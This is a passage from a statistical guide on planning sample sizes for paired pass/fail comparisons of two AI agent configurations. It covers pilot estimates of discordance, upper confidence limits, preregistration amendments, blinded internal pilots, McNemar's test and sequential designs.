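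Wang lists several exceptions to the rule. On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models close to guessing behave more like unrelated systems, so their paired variance can be up to twice the predicted value. Two results from SWE-Fixer, a system that repairs software, were also exceptions because a fixed filter had replaced a fresh attempt. The team could have the same problem if B reused some of A's attempts. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and the analysis does not adjust for clusters.

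Old records are most likely to mislead when the systems have improved since. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% but only 0.09 at 90%. If A and B pass about 90% of tasks and the team uses the variance of weaker agents that passed 50%, it will plan for 785 tasks when 283 would be enough. Planning for too few tasks is worse. If the older agents passed only 10% and A and B pass about half, the team will plan for 283 tasks when it needs 785, and its power will be about 39%. Where Wang's rule holds, the team can avoid both errors by applying it to the pass rate it expects for A and B.

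### Published standard deviations

A published standard deviation usually describes one model, so it doesn't show how often two models agree. For pass/fail scores, it may add no information beyond the accuracy. Wang notes that the error bars in many tables of the Llama 3 report are a function of accuracy, so a reader could have calculated them from the scores. Without item-level results, the team has to guess the correlation between A and B or assume there is none.

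A published standard error for the paired difference is much more useful. Squaring it and multiplying by the number of items gives the variance, so a standard error of 2 percentage points on 500 independent items gives a variance of 0.20. Miller recommends that model developers publish these paired figures along with the correlation between the models' scores.

The standard deviation across reruns of a benchmark cannot replace the variance across items, because every rerun uses the same items. In Wang's example, two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right. If both models give the same answers every time, the standard deviation across reruns is zero. But with a new set of 100 questions, the number that one model gets right would typically change by about 5, so a lead of two questions is weak evidence that the second model is better.

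Reruns would show the team only the 0.10 of variance that comes from differences between runs. With this figure, the formula would give a sample size of 314 tasks, which would provide only about 51% power. If the team also used it in the final analysis, the false-positive rate would be about 17% instead of 5%. Wang criticises the paper on Terminal-Bench, an agent benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on variance between runs.

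Reruns can be adequate if differences between questions contribute very little to the variance. Wang compared two models trained from the same starting point on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The error from the choice of questions was about a sixth of the error from run-to-run noise, so reruns captured almost all of the variance. But an evaluator needs question-level results to find this out. Those results also give a better estimate of the run-to-run noise. When Wang simulated five runs on 100 questions, the variance estimate calculated from the five overall scores had about 500 times the sampling variance of the one calculated from individual answers.

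### Upper bounds

If the team has no suitable data, it can use the largest possible variance. At pass rates of 60% and 55%, the variance is largest when A and B disagree on 85% of tasks. A test of 2,661 tasks would be large enough however often they disagree, but the team would have to write more than a thousand new tasks that it probably wouldn't need.

Researchers sometimes use a high value instead of the largest possible one. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026), an experiment that sent four fictitious résumés to each employer, had no pilot data on how strongly one employer's responses were correlated, so it followed earlier guidance and set the correlation at 0.30. For the team's families of four, that value would give a design effect of 1.9 and a requirement of 1,180 tasks, just within the team's supply. Such values can still be too low, as the correlation of about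 0.54 on DROP shows.

Xu and Chen used a pilot to set an upper bound on the variance. They wanted to show that the model Intern-S1-mini, with its reasoning mode off, was no more than 5 points worse on 527 mathematics problems than in a two-step setting. In that setting, the model first reasoned within 512 tokens and, if it ran out, answered again without reasoning. The two settings gave different answers to 32.5% of the pilot problems. Matching answers were either both right or both wrong, so the settings could differ in correctness on at most 32.5% of the pilot problems. Xu and Chen therefore used 0.325 as the bound.

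With this variance, they would have had a 52% chance of demonstrating the claim if the settings were equally accurate. After correction for 13 comparisons, the chance was 19%. For 80% power, they would have needed about 1,020 problems without the correction and 1,810 with it. The true chances could have been higher, because two different wrong answers count as a disagreement but add nothing to the variance. If half of the disagreements were like this, the chances would have been 81% without the correction and 48% with it.

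In the test, the setting without reasoning scored 34.2 points lower, so the result was clear despite the low planned power. A gap that large requires the two settings to differ in correctness on at least 34.2% of problems, but their answers differed on only 32.5% of problems in the pilot. The weakness in the bound is that it relied on an estimate from the pilot, and the true ceiling was probably a little higher.

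Xu and Chen could not plan every test from disagreement between answers alone. They also planned to test whether most of an accuracy gain came from questions to which only one setting gave a readable answer. To calculate the power of that test, they had to assume how often the answers would be right. For the model SmolLM3-3B, the planned power was 52% under one assumption and zero under another.

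### "Medium" effects

A standardised effect is a difference divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The formula gives 32 tasks for a medium effect whatever outcome is measured, but the size of that effect in percentage points still depends on the variance. If A and B disagree on 20% of tasks, a medium effect is a difference of 20 points, which would mean that A wins every time they disagree. With 32 tasks, the team would have only about a 10% chance of detecting the 5-point difference it cares about.

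In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) planned a large experiment this way. They studied whether the wording of options and the presence of a default influence people's choices after a simple or demanding conversation with a chatbot. They entered a medium effect of 0.3, on a scale for comparing proportions, into G*Power and got about 42 participants per condition. On this scale, 0.3 is a difference of 30 percentage points if people choose an option half the time on average, but 18 points if they choose it 90% of the time. The calculation does not show which difference the researchers had in mind.

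Earlier studies of the same six choices could have supplied better figures. On another standardised scale, Cohen's h, their effects ranged from 0.19 to 1.26. With 42 people per condition, a comparison has 80% power to detect an effect of about 0.61, and three of the six earlier effects were smaller than that. In Pilli and Nallur's 12 comparisons, the effects ranged from 0.04 to 0.79, and only three exceeded 0.61.

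Pilli and Nallur say they were more interested in comparing effects across conditions than in the significance of each effect. Such a comparison needs more people, because the difference between two independent effects has twice the variance of either one. With 42 people per condition, two effects would have to differ by about 0.86 for 80% power. The largest difference they found between simple and demanding conversations was about 0.53.

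Effect sizes from human studies are even less suitable when the participants are models. Lin warns that low variance in a model's responses can inflate significance, and advises researchers to calibrate effect sizes for such outcomes. Suppose answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1 among people but 0.25 across a model's runs. A shift of 0.1 points is then 0.1 standard deviations for people and 0.4 for the model, so the model study would need only a sixteenth as many observations to detect it. But a shift that small may not matter in practice.

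Researchers therefore need pilot data from the model itself. Lin suggests giving it the complete questionnaire in 5 to 100 separate sessions, or continuing until the 95% interval for its average score is narrow enough, for example ±0.2 on a five-point scale. Reaching ±0.2 would take about 24 sessions if the standard deviation of the scores were 0.5, and about 96 if it were 1.

Lin also recommends testing different wordings of the same question, because repeated sessions do not measure how much the wording matters. In one study Lin cites, GPT-4's accuracy on a test of reasoning about false beliefs fell from 97.5% to zero when the researchers placed an object on a box instead of in it. Repeated runs of either version alone would have shown almost no variance.

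## Replacing a placeholder variance before the test data are opened

So far the team has planned with an assumed discordance rate of 0.20. It now has to run its pilot, replace that figure and recalculate the sample size, all before either configuration attempts a test task. Readers can check this step only if the team wrote down, before it saw the pilot results, how it would replace the figure.

### Why plans contain placeholders

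Teams often have to write a plan before they can know the variance. The configurations may be unfinished or the scoring code may still be changing, while whoever allocates the computing time wants a number now. Registering before the pilot also shows readers that the team chose its 5 points and its two-sided test without knowing how A and B compared, even on validation tasks.

People may forget that the 0.20 is a placeholder. A requirement of 621 tasks looks equally precise whether the 0.20 came from data or from a guess, and it can end up in the final plan because nobody replaced the guess.

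The final sample size can be very different from the provisional one. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) sets out a protocol for testing how accuracy and cost depend on the language of the prompt and the language of the model's reasoning. Each item is run on three models, with three reasoning-length limits and 22 language combinations, for a total of 198 runs. The provisional sample size is 240 items, or 47,520 runs. This matches the output of the task generator, which produces ten items for each of eight task types at each of three difficulty levels.

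Zhu and Wang then simulated the whole design, increasing the number of items in steps of 12. The design first reached their target of 90% power at 2,352 items, which would take 465,696 runs. They don't adopt this number either, because the simulation rests on synthetic assumptions about the effects and variances. They leave the entry for the selected sample size empty until a pilot on separate items provides real inputs. This is safer than entering a provisional number, which someone could mistake for a decision.

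A rough calculation also suggests that 240 items would be too few. The protocol's provisional smallest effect of interest for accuracy is 2 percentage points. If two conditions disagreed on 10% of items, a single comparison would need 1,955 items to detect a 2-point difference with 80% power. This calculation is not directly comparable to one for the protocol's main claims, which average over models and languages, lowering the variance, but also require more power and a correction for several tests.

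### What the replacement rule has to settle

The registered rule should leave the team nothing to decide after the pilot. Anyone who applies it to the pilot records should get the same number of test tasks.

The replacement rule needs more detail than "we will update the variance from pilot data". Suppose the team runs configurations A and B twice each on every validation task. It could count disagreements between A and B in the first runs only, in the second runs only, or averaged over all four pairings of a run of A with a run of B. If these methods gave rates between 0.28 and 0.34, the required sample size could range from 872 to 1,060 tasks. The rule therefore has to specify the estimator as well as the data. It should also specify which pilot counts if the team repeats it after fixing a bug.

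Rounding matters less, but it is easy to specify. The number of decimal places in the formula's constant can change the sample size by one task.

The team can keep its original 621 tasks as a minimum to protect the test against an implausibly low pilot estimate. If the pilot found only 12 discordant tasks, for example, the formula would give a sample size of 369. But if the true discordance rate is 0.20 after all, 369 tasks would provide only about 58% power.

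The floor should apply to usable observations, because exclusions can remove a large part of a sample. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether a probe (a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations) could identify a state on the path that the model had not chosen in a puzzle. The main analysis used only pairs of puzzles in which the model chose correctly both times. Sion preregistered that the result would be insufficient with fewer than 180 such pairs or fewer than 100 families of puzzles. The test set contained 4,800 puzzles of several kinds and produced 293 usable pairs from 200 families.

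The supply of tasks or the computing budget usually sets the ceiling on sample size. The team's ceiling is 1,200 tasks, and the rule has to specify what happens if the formula gives a larger number.

The best deadline for replacing the placeholder is before either configuration runs on a test task, because that is easier to verify than a date alone. The plan also needs a default other than the placeholder in case the pilot is never finished. Using all 1,200 tasks would be reasonable, because that is enough for any discordance rate up to about 0.38.

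Zhu and Wang also state that their pilot may be used to set the limits on reasoning length, check the timeouts, and estimate how often conditions disagree and how strongly results are related, but not to select the languages, models, hypotheses, expected directions or reporting thresholds. This leaves one gap, because the smallest effects of interest are also initial planning values and become final at the same freeze as the sample size. Readers should therefore check whether the 2 points changed at the freeze.

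### The pilot result

The team runs A and B once on each of the 100 validation tasks, with the final prompts, budgets and checker. Exactly one configuration passes on 31 of them, so d rises from 0.20 to 0.31. The variance is now 0.31 − 0.0025 = 0.3075, and

n = 7.85 × 0.3075 / 0.0025 = 965.55

This rounds up to 966 tasks, or 345 more than before. If the team had kept 621 and the true rate were 0.31, its power to detect a 5-point difference would have been about 61%.

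The calculation uses only the number of disagreements. If A alone passed 19 of the 31 tasks and B alone passed 12, A would lead by 7 points in the pilot, but the rule would still subtract the square of the registered δ, not of the 7-point lead.

### Changing other parts of the plan at the same time

The pilot result is no reason to change δ, which comes from the decision the team has to make. If the team replaced its δ of 5 points with the 7-point difference it saw in the pilot, the requirement would drop from 966 tasks to 489, and 489 tasks would give only about a 51% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. A less obvious version of the same mistake is to decide, after seeing the new requirement, that only differences of at least 6.2 points matter, which would make the original 621 tasks sufficient again.

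The team can have honest reasons to change δ. For example, it might learn that switching to A costs more than it thought, so that a 5-point gain would no longer justify the switch. But this is a new judgement about the decision, and it needs a separate entry in the record that explains it. Ideally, someone who has not seen the new sample size would make this judgement.

Exclusions are harder to separate from the variance because they change both the required sample size and the question the test answers. Suppose that 10 of the 31 disagreements arose because B ran out of time. If the team excluded those tasks, d would fall to 21 out of 90 and the required sample size to 725 tasks. The test would then compare A and B only on tasks that both finished, and would leave out a weakness of B that users would notice.

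Sometimes the planned test is wrong and the team has to replace it. After the probe failed its first confirmatory test, Sion designed new pairs of puzzles in which the correct answer switched from one puzzle to the other. The original analysis counted a pair as a success if the probe got both puzzles right, with 25% as the rate expected by chance. But a probe with no useful information could still give opposite answers to the two puzzles, and would then get both right half the time. In a simulation of this case, the test produced a false positive every time.

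Sion registered an amendment before collecting the model's activations on the new development puzzles. The amendment replaced the success rate for pairs with the accuracy on individual puzzles, compared this accuracy with 50%, and tested the averages for puzzle families. In simulations without a real effect, the corrected test produced false positives in 2.5% and 2.2% of datasets, against an intended 2.5%. Sion made the change because of an error that artificial data could demonstrate, and there were no results from the new puzzles yet to influence it. A new test has its own variance, so any power calculation for the old test no longer applies and a new one is needed.

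### Revising before registration and amending afterwards

If the team runs the pilot before it registers anything, it can revise its draft as often as it likes. The registration then contains 966 from the start, along with the pilot result that produced it. A short note on the earlier value is useful but not essential, because the team had not yet committed to anything.

After registration, the same change requires an amendment. The team should leave the original version readable and add a dated entry with the old and new numbers, the pilot records, the calculation and the reason. The entry must also state what anyone on the team has seen of the test data, because the registration date alone doesn't show this. An amendment made before the first test run still counts as planning. Once results start to arrive, changing the sample size needs different safeguards.

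If the registration already includes a rule for replacing the placeholder, readers only have to check the arithmetic. Otherwise, they have to judge whether the team tried several estimators or pilots and kept the most convenient number. Doing that would mainly affect the test's power. Because the pilot tasks are separate from the test tasks, a valid test still has a 5% false-positive rate when A and B are equally good, whatever sample size the team derives from the pilot.

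Low power can still benefit a team that hopes to find no significant difference. If B is much cheaper than A, the team may want to report that result, and a small test makes it more likely. Readers should look most closely at an amendment that reduces the sample when the claim depends on a null result.

An amendment also has to cover everything that depends on the changed entry. The team studying fake citations overlooked this. When it raises its sample to 966 tasks, it has to update the number of attempts to 1,932, and it should recalculate the power of any secondary comparison.

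### Allowing for error in the pilot

The new rate of 0.31 is still only an estimate from 100 tasks. If the true rate is higher, 966 tasks will be too few.

A study planned from the standard deviation in a small pilot is likely to have less power than intended. For clinical trials with measured outcomes, *On the use of a pilot sample for sample size determination* (Browne, 1995) proposed replacing that estimate with an upper confidence limit, a value that the true standard deviation would exceed in only a chosen share of cases. In Browne's simulations, an 80% limit gave a sufficient sample size in at least 80% of trials. Kieser and Wassmer (1996) explained this result analytically, calculated the average power under the method, and recommended sizes for the pilot.

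For pass/fail scores, the team can calculate the limit for d. With 31 disagreements in 100 tasks, the 80% one-sided upper limit is about 0.35, and the formula gives 1,091 tasks, which is 125 more than before but still within the supply. A 95% limit would be about 0.39 and require 1,218 tasks, more than the team has. The plan should also name the method for calculating the limit, because methods differ slightly. The exact binomial limit, which is more conservative, would raise the 80% value to about 0.355 and the requirement to about 1,108. If the validation tasks come in families, the limit also has to allow for the correlation within each family.

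Many evaluations use continuous scores, such as a grader's mark out of 100. For normally distributed differences, the upper limit on the variance is

upper limit = pilot variance × k / c

where k is the number of degrees of freedom, which is one less than the number of items for a single sample of paired differences. The value c is the point below which a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom falls 20% of the time. With 30 items, k is 29 and c is about 22.5. This means that one pilot in five will produce a variance less than 78% of the true one. Dividing 29 by 22.5 gives a factor of 1.29. With 100 items, the factor is 1.14.

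Suppose a pilot on 30 items finds a standard deviation of 20 marks for the paired difference, and the smallest effect of interest is 5 marks. The uncorrected formula gives 126 items. The correction raises this to about 162, or to about 143 if the same standard deviation came from 100 items.

*Estimating the sample size for a pilot randomised trial* (Whitehead, Julious and colleagues, 2016) lists the factors for trials with two separate groups. These factors are slightly larger than those for paired data because estimating two averages instead of one uses one more degree of freedom.

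| Total pilot size, two groups | 80% upper limit | 95% upper limit | Correction for average power of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.400 | 1.917 | 1.099 |
| 30 | 1.297 | 1.654 | 1.062 |
| 100 | 1.139 | 1.287 | 1.017 |
| 200 | 1.093 | 1.190 | 1.009 |

The last column uses a milder correction by Julious and Owen. It is designed to give 80% power on average across all the pilot results a team might have obtained, whereas Browne's is designed to give at least 80% power after most of them. The milder correction would raise the team's sample size from 966 tasks to about 982.

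The chi-square factors need checking before they are used for pass/fail differences. For the team, the factor of 1.14 and the limit on d give almost the same answer only because d is close to one-third, where the pilot variance is about as uncertain as it would be for normal data. If only 5 of the 100 tasks were discordant, the 80% limit on d would be about 0.07, or 43% above the estimate, but the chi-square factor would add only 14%. Continuous scores can cause a similar problem if a few items have extreme values, as often happens with running times and costs.

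### What the correction costs

An upper limit protects against an underpowered test by making most tests too large. Teare, Dimairo and colleagues (2014), in *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters*, measured the excess by simulating 10,000 pilots at each of several sizes. With an 80% limit, 80% of the planned trials were larger than necessary, and after small pilots the excess could reach 50%.

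Teare and colleagues concluded that running a larger pilot is much more efficient than inflating the estimate. For a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the best pilot size with an inflated estimate was around 90 people, but the pilot and trial together still needed more people than with an uninflated estimate from a pilot of 150. They recommend at least 70 people for estimating a standard deviation and 60 to 100 for estimating a rate, so the team's 100 tasks are at the top of the range for a rate.

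They also found that uncorrected estimates did reasonably well when researchers aimed for 90% power. Even pilots of 20 people then led to trials with at least 80% power more than three-quarters of the time. This would not suit the team, because aiming for 90% power at d = 0.31 requires 1,293 tasks, which is more than they would need using the upper limit.

The best size for the pilot depends on the size of the main study. Whitehead and colleagues report that Kieser and Wassmer, using an 80% limit, found a pilot of 20 to 40 people best for trials of 80 to 250. Larger trials justify larger pilots because the correction multiplies a larger sample size. For the team, the total number of pilot and test tasks is lowest with a pilot of about 75 tasks, but the total varies by less than ten for pilots of 50 to 100 tasks. The comparison favours the pilot even more in AI evaluation because the team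 can reuse its validation tasks for development, whereas patients in a separate pilot don't count towards the main trial.

The case for applying the correction depends on whether the team can revise the sample size later. If d is really 0.35, 966 tasks will give about 75% power instead of 80%. The team could recover this modest loss if its plan allows a revision once test data are arriving. *Blinded Sample Size Re-estimation Accounting for Uncertainty in Mid-Trial Estimation* (Maeda, Hattori and Friede, 2026) adapts the upper limit to that situation. If the number has to be final before the test, the extra 125 tasks would protect against the loss with little added effort, because the team has already written them. The team chooses 966 and will register a separate rule for revisions during the test.

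### When the new number is out of reach

Suppose only 800 test tasks were available. With d at 0.31, the minimum detectable effect would be about 5.5 points, and the power to detect a 5-point difference would be about 72%. The team could reasonably go ahead if it reported both figures before the test. It should still keep δ at 5 points and accept that a non-significant result would be weaker evidence against a difference of that size than the team originally wanted.

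The problem is worse if the tasks come in families of four with the design effect of 1.6 assumed earlier. The team would then need 387 families, or 1,548 tasks. Using all 1,200 available tasks would give only about 70% power, so the team would have to either write 87 more families or accept a minimum detectable effect of about 5.7 points.

If 800 independent tasks are available, repeated runs could make that number sufficient. Suppose 0.15 of the 0.3075 variance came from inconsistency between runs. Running each configuration twice per task would then reduce the variance to 0.2325, and 730 tasks would be enough. This would take 2,920 attempts instead of 1,932. The team would have to analyse averages over the two runs, so if its planned test accepts only a single pass or fail per task, it should include this option in the original rule.

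The team could also estimate the difference instead of testing it. With 800 tasks, the 95% interval would be about ±3.9 points. That may be precise enough for a rough comparison, but the team should choose this option before it knows the result.

Zhu and Wang commit to keeping data collection on hold, with the power target unchanged, if no design within their declared resources reaches that target. The rule is strict, and with 198 runs per item it may well apply. Its advantage is that nobody can use a shortage of computing time to justify lowering the target.

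On the redesigned puzzles, the probe identified the correct continuation of the unchosen path 52.1% of the time in the development data, where guessing would give 50% (p = 0.18). Sion estimated that a new test set of about 600 families would have power of about 0.35 if the true advantage over guessing were 2 percentage points. He therefore decided not to create the test set or run a confirmatory test, and reported the finding as exploratory.

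At that power, a null result would have been weak evidence against an advantage. A significant result would have overstated the true advantage by about two-thirds on average, because only unusually large measured advantages could have reached significance. Under the same assumptions, 80% power would have required roughly 1,900 families.

But Sion does not name a smallest effect of interest for this test. Its calculation relies instead on the advantage seen in the development data, which is a poor substitute. The 95% interval for the probe's accuracy ran from 48.0% to 55.7%. If only an advantage of 5 points or more mattered, the same 600 families would have given more than 95% power, and a null result would have been informative. The decision not to test is therefore easier to defend if an advantage as small as 2 points matters.

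### Specimen wording

The following registration text and amendment are an invented illustration based on the running example.

> The provisional sample size is 621 test tasks, which assumes a discordance rate of 0.20, a placeholder not based on data. Before running A or B on any test task, the team will run each configuration once on all 100 validation tasks, using the final prompts, budgets and scoring code. Crashes, refusals and timeouts count as failures. The share of tasks that exactly one configuration passes in the first complete run will replace 0.20 as d. The team will calculate n = 7.849 × (d − 0.0025) / 0.0025, round up to a whole task, and use at least 621 tasks. If the formula gives more than 1,200, the team will use all 1,200 tasks and publish the minimum detectable effect before the first test run. It will also use all 1,200 if the validation run is incomplete on the planned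 start date. The smallest effect of interest, the test, the significance level and the exclusions will stay as registered. A separate rule covers revisions during the test. Amendment 1 (dated, before any test run): A and B disagreed on 31 of the 100 validation tasks, so the registered formula raises the sample size from 621 to 966 test tasks and the number of planned attempts from 1,242 to 1,932. Nobody on the team has seen an output or score from a test task, and the rest of the plan is unchanged.

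## Changing the sample size after test data have begun to arrive

The team starts its test with a plan for 966 tasks, a number based on how often A and B disagreed on only 100 validation tasks. A few hundred test tasks will give a much better estimate of that disagreement rate. The team can use the new estimate to change the sample size without raising the false-positive rate, as long as the estimate does not show which configuration is ahead. If it does, the team needs a different test.

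### How an internal pilot works

An internal pilot is the first part of the confirmatory sample, which researchers use to re-estimate the variance and then keep in the final analysis. In the example, the team would

1. put the 1,200 test tasks in random order;
2. run A and B on the first 483 tasks, half of the planned 966;
3. count the discordant tasks and put the new d into the registered formula;
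4. continue in the same order until it reaches the new number;
5. test the difference once, on all the tasks from both parts.

Suppose 169 of the 483 tasks are discordant. Then d is 0.35, the formula gives a total of 1,091 tasks, and the team runs another 608 instead of another 483. After the first 483 tasks, the standard error of d is about 2 percentage points, compared with nearly 5 after the validation run. The random order matters because the team doesn't know in advance how many tasks it will run. If the list began with coding tasks and A were better only at coding, a small final sample would favour A.

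The team could also pool the validation and test results, for a total of 1,070 tasks. *Sample size re-estimation incorporating prior information on a nuisance parameter* (Mütze, Schmidli and Friede, 2018) simulated clinical trials that combined earlier variance estimates with the one from the internal pilot. This helped when the earlier estimates matched the new trial, but the internal pilot alone generally did better when they conflicted with it. Since developers may have tuned A on the validation tasks, the team has good reason to use the test tasks alone.

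These methods come from statistics and medicine. *A Unified Framework for Robust Blinded Sample Size Re-estimation* (Xu, Li and Friede, 2026) traces them to a two-stage procedure that Stein published in 1945. For normally distributed data, Stein's procedure uses the variance from the first stage both to set the total sample size and to run the final test. The false-positive rate is exactly as intended because the estimated variance carries no information about the average. But the test doesn't use the second-stage data to estimate the variance, so after a first stage of 10 observations, the result has to be at least 2.26 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of 1.96, however large the second stage is.

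Wittes and Brittain brought the idea into clinical trials in 1990. In their version, researchers estimate the variance from all the data and then run the ordinary test. This makes better use of the data, but the false-positive rate is no longer exact.

The team also has to state in the plan whether the sample can shrink. Under a restricted rule, the final sample is never smaller than originally planned, while under an unrestricted rule it can fall as low as the size of the internal pilot. If only 130 of the 483 tasks were discordant, the formula would give 838 tasks, so the team would run 838 under an unrestricted rule and the planned 966 under a restricted one. Maeda and colleagues reanalysed a trial of software for programming brain implants in which a review after 22 of the 72 planned patients implied that 38 would be enough, but the investigators kept to 72.

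A maximum sample size is just as important. *An internal pilot design for prospective cancer screening trials* (Brinton, Ringham and Glueck, 2015) discusses a proposed trial to compare two oral cancer tests, with every participant taking both. The trial would need 2,450 people if 12.1% of the population had suspicious lesions, but 116,100 if only 0.2% did. The investigators could afford at most 30,000 and needed at least 800 for another of their aims.

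The team chooses a restricted rule with a ceiling of 1,200 tasks. It could instead skip the internal pilot and plan to run all 1,200 from the start, which would give about 84% power at d = 0.35. An internal pilot is worthwhile if attempts are expensive or if the team wants to keep some tasks unopened for a later comparison.

### Why a variance estimate can distort the error rate

In a trial with two groups, the usual variance estimate measures how far outcomes scatter around each group's own average, so computing it requires knowing which patients are in which group. Using this estimate to set the sample size also slightly biases the final test. If the internal pilot happens to show too little scatter, the trial stays small, and the low estimate carries over into the final test and makes the difference look more significant than it is. If the pilot happens to show too much scatter, the trial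 grows, and the additional data tend to correct the estimate.

The distortion is usually small. Xu and colleagues simulated 100,000 trials for each of several designs, with an intended one-sided false-positive rate of 0.025. The actual rate was about 0.027 when the variance estimate used the group averages, whether the internal pilot had 5, 10 or 50 patients per group.

The increase in the false positive rate can be much larger in small studies. Brinton and colleagues simulated 648 scenarios for paired screening trials with an intended rate of 0.05. The median rate was 0.0495, but the highest was 0.084, and the excess occurred mainly where the original plan had fewer than 50 participants. It can also occur in larger studies. In their example with 84 planned participants and a sample size recalculated after 42, the rate could reach 0.054, which they corrected by testing at a level of 0.0463.

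A blinded estimate ignores which group each outcome belongs to and measures the scatter of all the outcomes around their common average. If the group averages differ, the estimate is a little too high. A difference of half a standard deviation adds about 6% to the variance, and so to the sample size. A low estimate no longer makes a significant result more likely, because when the total scatter is low, the difference between the groups so far also tends to be small, and the two effects offset each other. In the same simulations by Xu and colleagues, the blinded method had false-positive rates between 0.0245 and 0.0259, and chance variation in the simulation could explain most of the difference from 0.025.

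A very small internal pilot can be unreliable even when the review is blinded. In one of Maeda and colleagues' calculations, a trial that needed 32 patients per group had only 75% power if the blinded review used 10 patients in total. Using an upper confidence limit for the variance raised the power to 82%. Maeda and colleagues choose the confidence level that brings the power up to its target. This level depends on the size of the internal pilot but not on the unknown variance, so researchers can register it in advance.

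The drawback is that the final sample size becomes very unpredictable. In a trial on inflammation of the pancreas, investigators planned for 24 patients, reviewed the variance after 12 and raised the number to 65. Maeda and colleagues' method would have given 80. A correction for average power could matter for an evaluation with a few dozen expensive tasks, but it would change the team's sample size by less than 1% because the internal pilot has 483 tasks.

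Xu and colleagues address a separate problem, extreme values, with a robust blinded estimate that gives them less weight. They tested it on simulated trials in which 10% of treated patients had outcomes with four times the usual standard deviation. With internal pilots of 50 patients per group, the ordinary blinded method gave a sample size of about 114 patients per group and had 80% power. One version of the robust method gave about 76 and had only 64% power, because the final test still compared ordinary averages, which include the extreme values. By Xu and colleagues' measure of efficiency, which adjusts the sample size for the power achieved, the robust method was only about 4% more efficient in this case.

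A team that plans to compare average running times or costs should therefore use the ordinary variance. A robust variance is appropriate when the final test also limits the influence of extreme values.

### Counting disagreements without revealing the winner

With pass/fail scores, the team can avoid the distortion completely. A script scores both configurations, stores the results where nobody on the team can read them, and prints only the number of discordant tasks, meaning those that one configuration passed and the other failed. At the end, the team uses the exact version of McNemar's test to check whether A won more of the discordant tasks than fair coin flips would explain.

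If A and B are equally good, a discordant task (one that only one of them passes) is equally likely to have been passed by A or by B. If the tasks are also independent, the winners of the discordant tasks are like a series of fair coin tosses, and you can't tell from which tasks are discordant how the tosses came out. The sample-size rule uses only the number of discordant tasks, so the tosses are still fair after the rule has set the final sample.

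If that sample contains M discordant tasks, the probability that A won exactly w of them is

P(w) = M! / (w! × (M − w)! × 2ᴹ)

This holds for every M, regardless of how the rule produced it. The exact test uses this distribution to set its cutoff. With 382 discordant tasks, for example, A has to win at least 211 to be significantly better. The false-positive rate is at most 5% for each possible M, so its average over all possible values of M is also at most 5%.

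For the same reason, the team could recalculate d even after every task and still use the exact test at the end, provided that only the discordance results influence when it stops.

Other information can easily reveal which configuration is ahead. The two pass rates would show this immediately, and the computing bill for each configuration might too, if failed attempts tend to run until they hit the token limit. The variance can reveal the size of the lead, though not which configuration holds it. Suppose A leads by 10 points after 483 tasks, of which 169 are discordant. If the script used the actual variance of D instead of the registered formula, it would return a sample size of 1,068 tasks instead of 1,091. Anyone who knew the number of discordant tasks could then calculate the lead from the new sample size. With the registered formula, the new sample size reveals only d, which is still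 an upper limit on the lead.

The coin-toss argument fails if tasks come in families, because tosses within a family are not independent. With a design effect of 1.6, a test that ignored the families would have a false-positive rate of about 12%, even if the team never changed the sample size. The team cannot detect this problem from the number of discordant tasks, which does not show whether wins within a family tend to go to the same configuration.

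One solution is to treat each family as a unit. The script adds up D within each family, squares the total, and prints only the average of these squares. The team can use this average to calculate how many families it needs. The final test compares A's lead with the leads that result from swapping A and B at random, a whole family at a time.

This is exact only if A and B, when equally good, are equally likely to win a family by any given margin. Single tasks always meet the equivalent condition, but families may not, because A could win many families narrowly while B wins a few by a wide margin. With hundreds of families, the resulting error should be small.

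### Looking at who is ahead

Re-estimating the variance is very different from adding data until the result is significant. Suppose the team tests A against B after 240 tasks, and adds another 240 whenever p is above 0.05, up to a total of 1,200. If A and B are equally good, the team still has about a 14% chance of getting a significant result in one of the five tests. The chance would be 23% if each test used a separate set of tasks, but it is lower here because each test reuses the earlier data. With two equally spaced tests, the chance is about 8%, and with ten it is about 19%. If the team could continue forever, it would eventually get a significant result.

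A subtler version is to look at the lead halfway through and calculate how many more tasks would make it significant. *Adaptive trial designs* (Kairalla, Coffey and colleagues, 2012) describes a long controversy over this practice in medicine. In draft guidance at the time, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that it could be inefficient, raise the false-positive rate and exaggerate the treatment effect. Kairalla and colleagues add that an investigator who knows the rule for changing the sample size could work out the effect from the new size. They have fewer concerns about internal pilots that use only the variance to adjust the sample size, and encourage their wider use.

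A team can plan to change the sample size based on the observed lead if it also plans to use a different final test. The team calculates one test statistic for the tasks before the change and another for the tasks after it, then combines the two with weights fixed in advance. If A and B are equally good, each statistic has its usual distribution however many tasks the team adds, so the false-positive rate stays at 5%. But if the team adds more tasks than it planned, each later task counts for less than each earlier one.

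### Tests that allow early stopping

Group-sequential designs let researchers test the difference several times and stop as soon as the result is clear. They keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by using a threshold stricter than 0.05 for each test. Pocock's version uses the same threshold every time. The O'Brien–Fleming version makes early stopping very difficult and keeps the last threshold close to 0.05.

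Anytime-valid tests let the team check the results after every task, with no fixed schedule. One such test works like a series of bets. With d at 0.31 and a true lead of 5 points, A would win about 58% of the discordant tasks. The team starts with one unit of money and puts half on A and half on B. Whenever A wins a discordant task, the team multiplies the money on A by 1.16 and the money on B by 0.84. Whenever B wins one, it swaps the two multipliers. If A and B are equally good, the expected total never changes, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore declare a difference as soon as the total reaches 20.

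The table shows the cost of each design for independent tasks, with d = 0.31, a true lead of 5 points and 80% power.

| Design | Threshold for a significant result | Maximum number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | p below 0.05 | 966 |
| Five looks, O'Brien–Fleming | p below 0.000005 at the first look, rising to 0.041 at the last | About 995 |
| Five looks, Pocock | p below 0.016 at every look | About 1,190 |
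| A look after every task, betting test | Total of 20 units | About 1,300 |

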